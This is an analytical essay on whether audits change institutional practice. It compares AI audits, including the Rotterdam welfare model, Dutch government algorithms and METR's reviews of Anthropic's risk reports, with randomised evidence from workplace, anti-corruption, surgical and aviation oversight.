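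The AstraZeneca study is better evidence about how an organisational audit proceeds than about what it achieves. It also covers only one company, which volunteered. A company that lets a researcher watch for a year is probably more interested in the results than most.

### Public auditors in the Netherlands

Public audit offices can audit an organisation without being invited. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines central government, checked nine algorithms used by public bodies against requirements for governance, data and models, privacy, computer security and ethics. Three met all of the basic requirements. Weaknesses among the other six included poor control over how the algorithm performed, a risk of bias, and inadequate protection against unauthorised access.

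The Court reports to parliament and can't order a ministry to change anything. Two years later it surveyed AI across central government and found 433 systems at 70 organisations. Only about 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. This suggests that other government organisations had not learned much from the earlier audit. The survey did not re-examine the nine algorithms in that audit, whose owners may have fixed every fault.

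Rotterdam is the clearest case of an audit followed by a change in practice. From 2017 the city used a machine-learning model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients a year and help choose whom to investigate for fraud or error. In April 2021 the Rotterdam Court of Audit, which reports to the elected city council, warned in *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology") that the model could produce biased results. The city had left out nationality but used facts such as a person's command of Dutch, which can stand in for nationality. The auditors also criticised how the city had divided responsibility for the ethics of its algorithms.

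Rotterdam stopped using the model later that year. In 2023 journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED*, who had obtained the model, confirmed the auditors' worry when they found that it gave higher scores to women, parents and people not fluent in Dutch, among others.

The audit was only one source of pressure on Rotterdam. The Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal three months before the report came out, and any official in charge of a fraud model had reason to be nervous. The auditors still deserve a good part of the credit, because they named a particular model and explained what was wrong with it, and the city withdrew it. How much people gained depends on what replaced the model, since the city still had to decide whom to investigate and a caseworker's hunch can be as unfair as a score. To measure the gain, the city would need to compare how many people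 it investigated for no good reason before and after the withdrawal, and no such comparison seems to have been published.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

At AI companies, most of the visible effects of audits so far have been on documents. In March, METR (2026) published two reviews of Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. One covered the original February version, and the other covered a 3 March draft that METR expected the public version to resemble.

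METR did the same in May with a different report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote that none believed it could. Five employees had at first given less reassuring answers, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify, but one of the five never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no.

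METR then wrote a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the sentence, and would also add the word "modest" where the report had left it out. This updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, drops both complaints and keeps the larger ones:

- The lowest answer on offer was a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 49% had to tick the same box.
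- The survey opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule the capability in or out, and a table heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see".
- Sixteen people is a small sample, and earlier METR research suggests that people judge AI's effect on their own work badly.
- Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out danger. If AI ran every experiment while people only chose the direction, research could still accelerate enormously.

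METR agreed that the risk was very low but considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field.

After nearly two months of review, METR expected two corrections of wording. The first was useful, because readers would otherwise have been wrongly told that all 16 employees had said no. But correcting a sentence doesn't change how anyone at Anthropic works, or even how the company runs its next survey. METR also recommended that Anthropic report figures that would reveal acceleration sooner. Anthropic's August risk report did discuss such leading indicators, but the company was already monitoring for signs of acceleration in February, so it might have done this without the recommendation.

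#### The threshold in November

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. In a document published in August, the company said its indicators pointed to less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company was less confident and called it "plausible" that the overall factor exceeded two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, so "less than two" was true but less informative than "about two".

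On 5 November METR published its view that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, relate. Five days later Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. This looks like a company giving way to its auditor. The full sequence, most of it set out by Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, is less tidy:

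| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August to 29 October | METR studies Anthropic's internal data and interviews staff |
| 26 October | Anthropic's filing to sell shares warns that it might notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | An amended filing admits that this has already happened once, and adds that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the August report and its own estimate of the acceleration |
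| 9 November | Anthropic says its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met the threshold by itself, though it is uncertain |
| 10 November | A second amendment says Anthropic has met the threshold |

Anthropic had made most of the change by 2 November, three days before METR published anything about the acceleration, so publication can't have caused that step. METR's work still might have, because its researchers had spent 11 weeks asking Anthropic's staff about this question, and Anthropic had to read their reports before publication to redact them.

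There are other explanations. Anthropic may have had new results from models that it hasn't released. A company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to tell investors about anything important, whatever an evaluator thinks. And according to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. If so, METR may have told the company little that it didn't already believe.

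Anthropic also did not concede METR's point about the July models, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking those models had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic based its November determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this because the threshold applies when the company observes or expects a doubling. Cotra (2026) went further than either organisation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already, though she was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the redacted evidence.

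An auditor with access to Anthropic's emails could probably determine how much METR influenced the new wording. She would look for when somebody first proposed it and the reason they gave. If the draft of 2 November followed a meeting about METR's findings, that would be good evidence of influence. If the draft came from the lawyers preparing the share sale, METR had less influence.

It is unclear whether the determination will change any practice. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders, human or AI. It also plans more ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned. In the November filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". A later reviewer could check whether the recording has started, who looks at the results and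 whether anyone has stopped work because of them.

Companies also influence their reviewers' documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that METR made minor changes to the review after feedback from Anthropic, but none to its conclusions. Checking a draft with the organisation it describes is normal and often catches mistakes, but it means a revised document doesn't prove which side persuaded the other.

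### What effective audits have in common

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, studied how often audits led to concrete results such as a redesigned product, a recall, a new company policy or a ban. They collected 341 academic audit studies published between 2018 and 2022, and also examined audits by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies. They found that such results were fairly uncommon, and that AI audits produce them less consistently than audits in older fields do.

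They connect an audit's effect to its design, its method and the institutions around it, and they treat testing as one of four stages. Before testing, somebody has to find out what harm to look for, perhaps by asking the people affected, and then state the standard the system should meet. After testing, somebody has to take the results to people who can act on them. An audit can fail at any of these other three stages even if its measurements are perfect.

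This fits the cases above reasonably well. Buolamwini, Gebru and Raji named particular products, published one number that anyone could compare, and measured again later. The auditors in Rotterdam had official access to a named model and reported to councillors who could question the people running it. Local Law 144 provides measurements but no standard to pass, and hardly anyone at the city used them for two years. METR had good access and stated its disagreements clearly, but could send them only to the company and the public.

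Two or three successes are too few to establish what makes an audit work, and the survey's coverage is limited. Birhane and colleagues drew most of their academic sample from computing conferences and chose well-established examples from other fields. Audits that lead to quiet repairs are easy to miss because they leave less evidence than audits that lead to bans. Birhane and colleagues also use "external auditor" only for people with no contract with the organisation they examine. METR, which works under a nondisclosure agreement, would count as internal by that definition, and the survey ends before arrangements like METR's became common.

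### The charge that audits are a ritual

The opposite view is that audits mostly protect the organisations they examine. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made the classic case in *The Audit Society* (1997), after auditing had spread rapidly through British public life. He argued that auditors can't watch everything an organisation does, so they check its systems of control instead, and the organisation responds by building controls that are easy to check. A clean report can then reassure everyone while the work itself goes on much as before. When something goes wrong, people call for more auditing and rarely ask whether it was the right remedy.

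Power also described a less obvious danger, that an audit can change the organisation for the worse because staff start to work towards whatever the auditor can count. A hospital might teach its doctors to write excellent explanations for every override, leaving them less time with patients.

Critics have since made similar arguments about AI. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that a weak audit can excuse the harm it was supposed to reveal. Others worry that an auditor will try several datasets or versions of a model and report only the one with the best figures. One reason for this worry is that companies can tightly manage audits of their own software, as HireVue did.

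The charge holds only if an audit makes an organisation look more trustworthy and leaves its conduct unchanged. The cases differ on both points.

| Audit | Report published | Document revised | Practice changed | People better off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | Yes | Not the aim | Yes, probably because of the audit | Not measured |
| Local Law 144 | By few employers | No evidence | No evidence | Not measured |
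| AstraZeneca | Yes, by researchers | Unclear | Unclear | Attempted, with difficulty |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Not measured |
| Rotterdam Court of Audit | Yes | Unclear | Yes, partly because of the audit | Likely for some, not measured |
| METR, May 2026 | Yes | Two corrections expected | No evidence | Not measured |
| METR, November 2026 | Yes, with redactions | Yes, cause unclear | Planned | Too early to tell |

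Local Law 144 comes closest to Power's description, but it is a failure of enforcement more than a ritual. When it took effect, some news outlets reported that employers would have to prove their software free of racial and gender bias, which the law had never required. But an audit that nobody can find doesn't give anyone much comfort. The few employers that posted one may have gained some respectability from it, while the rest ignored the requirement or decided that it didn't apply to them.

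In its May review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but in the next sentence it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The review could therefore both help and harm Anthropic's credibility, depending on how far people read. In November, METR again published a conclusion without most of the evidence behind it, but its public criticism of the August report makes it hard to call the exercise a whitewash.

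Gender Shades and Rotterdam count against a sweeping version of Power's charge that audits are empty. In both, the auditors examined what a system did to people, not just whether the organisation had a policy. But Power's argument applies most naturally to audits of controls, and an audit of approval chains and incentives mostly examines controls. AstraZeneca is the nearest example of such an audit, but its outcomes were the hardest to measure, so it doesn't settle whether these audits work.

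An audit can be worthwhile even when it leads to no changes. Three of the nine Dutch algorithms met every basic requirement in 2022, so leaving them unchanged was the right response.

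## What do audits and inspections in other fields achieve?

Researchers in other fields have studied audits by counting injuries, deaths and missing money, and in several cases the organisations to be audited were chosen by lottery. Hardly anyone has counted how many people an AI system harmed before and after an audit.

The lottery matters because inspectors normally go where they expect trouble. If a factory has 20 injuries one year, is inspected, and has 12 the next, the inspection may have helped, or the first year may just have been unusually bad. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that standard comparisons of inspected workplaces with others can be highly inaccurate, even after researchers match the workplaces or adjust for known differences. If a lottery picks the workplaces, the inspected and uninspected groups start out alike on average, so a later difference probably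 comes from the inspections.

### Workplace inspections

California's workplace safety regulator chooses some of its inspections at random in industries with many injuries. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces inspected in this way with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (plausible range 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (plausible range 8% to 51%). The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

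The US Department of Labor, in a review of the same title, rates this as moderate evidence of cause and effect because the design was only partly random. The regulator drew firms at random for inspection, but the researchers didn't have its list, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms on the list. But the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely. The injury figures came from compensation claims, which employers can discourage, though serious injuries are hard to hide and the fall in costs suggests that serious injuries fell too.

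A later study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), used a federal programme that assigned some inspections at random. It found that inspected workplaces had 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years. It also estimated that the regulator could have prevented more than twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces with the highest predicted numbers. So although random selection is the best way to learn whether inspections work, it may not be the best way to use a limited number of inspectors.

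### Audits of public money

In 2003, 608 Indonesian villages were about to surface dirt roads with government grants of around $8,800 each. For the study *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) arranged for the government's audit agency to tell 283 of them, in randomly chosen subdistricts, that it would certainly audit their road. The other villages had the usual 4% chance of an audit.

Olken measured how much money went missing without relying on the auditors. Engineers dug holes in each finished road to measure the sand, rock and gravel, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. The team used this information to estimate what the road had cost, then compared the estimate with what the village claimed to have spent. It also built four short roads to see how much material normally disappears when nobody steals any.

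The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28% to 20%. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, so the reduction came from the expectation of an audit and from a first round of visits. In that round, auditors went to one village in each subdistrict to show that the threat was real.

A fifth of the money still went missing when everybody knew the auditors were coming. The auditors reported a problem in 90% of villages, but mostly found breaches of procedure, such as missing receipts or a purchase without written bids, which didn't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. But the auditors read their results aloud at an open village meeting, which probably worried village heads who needed votes. Where the head faced re-election within two years, missing spending in audited villages was only about 6%.

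Some of the corruption may also have changed form. The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road. Olken considers favouritism the more likely explanation, but officials might instead have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

He also tested two ways of getting villagers to watch the project themselves, which were invitations to meetings and anonymous comment forms. Neither had a significant effect on average. The forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed them without involving village officials. Anonymous safety reports at a company may likewise be less effective if they go through managers or the company's own lawyers.

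Brazil's audits carried a greater risk of prosecution. From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by public lottery, sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two, and published the reports online. By early 2015 it had audited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) compared municipalities being audited for the first time with those that had been audited before, and found that corruption was 8% lower in those audited before.

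This 8% is a relative fall, so it is much smaller than the fall in Indonesia, where missing spending dropped by 8 percentage points, or nearly 30%. But the studies measured different effects. Olken compared villages that expected an audit with villages that mostly didn't. In Brazil, both groups faced the same chance of a new audit, so the 8% is the remaining effect of a past audit, often after the mayor had changed.

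A past audit also made legal action against a municipality's officials 20% more likely. Avis and colleagues' model of how mayors respond to these risks attributes 72% of the fall in corruption to fear of legal consequences. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but other results also suggest that audits deter corruption. Where there were local media, each additional audit of a neighbouring municipality reduced corruption by 7.5%, presumably because mayors heard about those audits.

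Avis and colleagues also summarise a study in Puerto Rico, where audit reports published just before an election reduced corruption, but the effect had faded by the time of later audits. In another Brazilian experiment they describe, the government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them in a year's time. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about a fifth.

Brazil's lottery audits reduced corruption but had no detectable effect on mismanagement, which is discouraging for anyone who audits AI. A mayor who takes bribes knows it and can stop when the risk of being caught rises, but an official who runs a muddled procurement office may not know what to change. The same may be true of a committee if each member assumes that somebody else has checked the model.

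### The surgical safety checklist

A checklist that staff must complete before they proceed is like an approval chain, and surgeons have tested one on a very large scale. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, everyone gives their name and role, and a nurse confirms the count of sponges and needles.

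In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) introduced a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 afterwards. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and almost all of them adopted one. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes before and after adoption, covering more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals.

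| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Complications before | Complications after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hospitals, 2007–08 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Ontario, 2008–10 | 0.71% | 0.65% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010. People have explained the difference between the two studies in several ways.

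One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams ticked the boxes without doing what the checklist asked. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and a founder of the patient safety movement, argued in an editorial that "gaming is universal" and that true compliance must have been far below 98% (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*). Nobody watched Ontario's operating rooms, but observers elsewhere have found such gaps. Colorado's hospitals said the checklist was standard practice, but trained observers recorded 854 cases at ten hospitals and found that compliance fell short (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*). Urbach and colleagues note that staff at a Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory fully completed it in only 39% of operations.

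Box-ticking is probably not the whole explanation. If genuine use cuts complications by 36%, as in the first study, and Ontario's teams genuinely used the checklist as often as the Dutch hospital did, complications should have fallen by about 14%, to 3.3%. The Ontario data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 10%. The same calculation predicts an 18% fall in deaths, which is consistent with the data. So either genuine use was even rarer in Ontario than at the Dutch hospital, or the checklist helped less in Ontario than in the first study.

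The checklist may have done less good in Ontario because the province introduced it differently. Each of the eight original hospitals had a local project leader, management support, training materials and a full-time data collector. Ontario required no team training. Leape says in PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015) that the checklist is a tool for making everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, which a ministry can't achieve by announcing a rule. A randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals suggests the checklist can work. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015), complications there fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, while the fall in deaths from 1.6% to 1.0% was not statistically significant.

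According to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*, the surgeon Atul Gawande, who helped create the checklist, suggested that the Ontario study had too few operations, that the cases were not complex enough and that three months was too short. Urbach and colleagues reply that their study was large enough to detect effects like those found in earlier studies, and that they found no significant fall in deaths among emergency patients either. Ontario's hospitals were also safer to begin with, so they had less to gain. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found no significant fall in deaths in any study from a developed country. A later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, reports a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths in Scotland, which had a national programme, but surgery tends to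 get safer over time anyway.

The first study may also have exaggerated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and the staff knew that researchers were watching them. Hospitals are more likely to publish their results when they see an improvement. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) appraised three reviews that pooled the research. All three favoured the checklist, but he rated confidence in their results as "critically low".

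The checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, but nobody knows precisely how much. Auditors can draw a firmer lesson from the reported compliance rate of 98%, which did not show whether patients were safer. Ontario published hospitals' rates, which gave them a reason to report high ones.

### Hospital inspections

Most hospitals in the United States choose a private accreditor to inspect them against set standards, while others have a government inspection. *Association between Patient Outcomes and Accreditation in US Hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared about 4,400 hospitals of both kinds. Among older patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that was not significant at the threshold the researchers had set. For surgical patients the rate was 2.4% in both groups. The study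 shows that private accreditation has little advantage over government inspection, but it can't show the effect of inspection itself because every hospital was inspected.

Hospital inspections themselves seem to reduce patient deaths, at least briefly. The largest US accreditor arrives without warning and stays for about a week. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during these visits with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Among those admitted during a visit, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment, the difference was about 12 fewer deaths per 10,000 patients, though it could plausibly be as small as one.

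If the effect is real, staff gave better care while inspectors were in the building and then went back to normal. The surprise visit kept managers from preparing, but staff could still change their behaviour once the inspectors arrived.

### Boeing's safety staff

The closest parallel to an audit of approval chains comes from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets certain Boeing employees approve aircraft work on its behalf. These employees may have to decide against the company that sets their pay. After two 737 MAX crashes, Congress required an expert panel to examine this arrangement. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, held over 250 interviews and used seven surveys before reporting in February 2024.

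The panel found that Boeing's senior managers and other staff had different views of the company's safety culture, and that employees with delegated powers doubted whether they could report problems without retaliation. CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024) reports that some of these employees said managers had treated them differently or moved them to other work. Others told the panel they had missed an expected pay rise after raising safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing said it strictly prohibits retaliation.

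Someone can miss a pay rise for many reasons, and the published findings don't show how often retaliation happened. But the panel's main conclusion was about the unit's structure, so it doesn't depend on any one case. Boeing began reorganising the unit in 2021 and 2022 but hadn't finished, and the structure still allowed retaliation, including through salary decisions. An auditor could reach the same kind of conclusion at an AI company by checking who sets the pay of the people who can block a release.

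The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA accepted them all and said it was tracking each one, in FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Regulators have since taken several steps:

- In September 2025 the FAA proposed a fine of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It said that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to sign off a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the member had judged that the aircraft did not meet the standards.
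- Boeing paid the fine in 2026. The payment went undisclosed, as Ryan (2026), in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, reports, until the FAA confirmed it in September to the news agency behind Reuters' *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026).
- In July 2026 the FAA decided that Boeing could again take responsibility for certifying all of its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to AP's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026).
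- In November 2026 the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*.

The pressure to sign off the 737 MAX supports what the panel heard from staff. But the violations had ended by the month the panel reported, so they can't show whether its recommendations worked. The FAA's decision to return certification to Boeing suggests that it saw an improvement, though the panel had also criticised the FAA. Nobody appears to have published a measure of retaliation before and after the review. Crash numbers can't substitute for one, because crashes are too rare for a change over two years to mean much.

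### What the effective audits had in common

| Audit or inspection | Selection and warning | What the organisation or its leaders could lose | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California workplaces | Chosen at random, normally no warning | Fines | Injuries 9.4% lower |
| Indonesian roads | Areas chosen at random, months of warning | Reputation, elections, rarely prosecution | Missing spending 8 points lower |
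| Brazilian municipalities | Public lottery | Elections, prosecution | Corruption 8% lower at a later audit |
| Ontario checklists | Every hospital, reporting on itself | Reputation | No significant change |
| US hospital inspections | Regular visits on unannounced dates | Accreditation | Deaths slightly lower during the visit |
| Boeing panel | One company, required by law | Fines, delegated powers | Not measured |

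These audits differ in too many ways for anyone to separate the effect of each feature, but some comparisons are informative.

Audits can work without being a surprise. Theft fell in Indonesian villages even though they had months of warning, because villagers can't fake the depth of gravel in a road on the day the auditors arrive. Surprise is more useful when auditors watch behaviour, which people can change for a week. Logs and messages from before an AI audit are more like the road than like staff behaviour during a hospital inspection.

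The evidence for penalties is stronger. Audits in Indonesia had the greatest effect where a village head could soon lose an election, and in Brazil their effect seems to have come mostly from fear of the courts. In Gujarat, auditors reported to a regulator that could punish polluters. The size of the penalty presumably matters too. A $3.1 million fine is tiny for Boeing, whose revenue was about $66 billion in 2024, but losing the power to certify its own aircraft disrupts its business.

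The benefit of publication depends on what is published. Voters in Indonesia and neighbouring mayors in Brazil learned of independent findings, whereas Ontario published hospitals' self-reported figures. Auditors also need to return, because improvements faded in Puerto Rico and ended within weeks in American hospitals.

### Would the same methods work for AI?

The inspection studies needed a countable harm. Wrongful loss of welfare benefits is one, because independent caseworkers can recheck a random sample of an agency's decisions and count the people affected. But a realistic effect would be hard to detect. If an audit cut wrongful suspensions by a tenth, from 5% of decisions to 4.5%, a study would need about 28,000 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change, and more if decisions from the same office tend to resemble each other.

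Frontier AI companies are harder to study because there are only a few of them and the catastrophes that worry safety researchers, like plane crashes, are too rare for a count to be informative. An auditor could instead count smaller events, such as changes that reached users without approval. But if the company does the counting itself, it may start classifying fewer events as changes, so an outsider needs access to the underlying records.

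The audited practice also has to stay the same long enough for a finding to be useful. The gravel in a road stays in place after construction, so auditors can check it later, and Brazil's auditors could examine three or four years of spending at once. An update to an AI system can make a measured catch rate out of date, but findings about pay rules and decision rights usually last longer.

Penalties are currently the weakest point. Courts and parliaments can punish a welfare agency, but often years later, as with Robodebt. Most of the EU's duties for high-risk AI don't apply until December 2027, the White House Accord is voluntary, and New York City has hardly enforced Local Law 144. An AI company that receives a bad report today mainly risks embarrassment. Embarrassment was enough to worry an Indonesian village head who had to face his neighbours at a meeting, but it may not be enough for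 executives whose customers never read the report.

Harsher penalties might still do little to reduce unintentional mismanagement if AI organisations respond as Brazil's municipalities did. California's inspections are more encouraging, because injuries fell even though few employers injure people deliberately. An inspector who points to an unguarded saw tells the employer what to fix. An auditor can be just as specific by reporting that an override takes 20 minutes, but a finding that "the safety culture is weak" gives managers little to act on.

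A government could test this with the methods described above. A welfare department with 200 offices using the same software, for example, could audit 100 of them, chosen at random, and a year later have independent caseworkers reopen 300 or more decisions at each of the 200. The audited offices would need to know that they could face penalties, and the caseworkers shouldn't know which offices had been audited.
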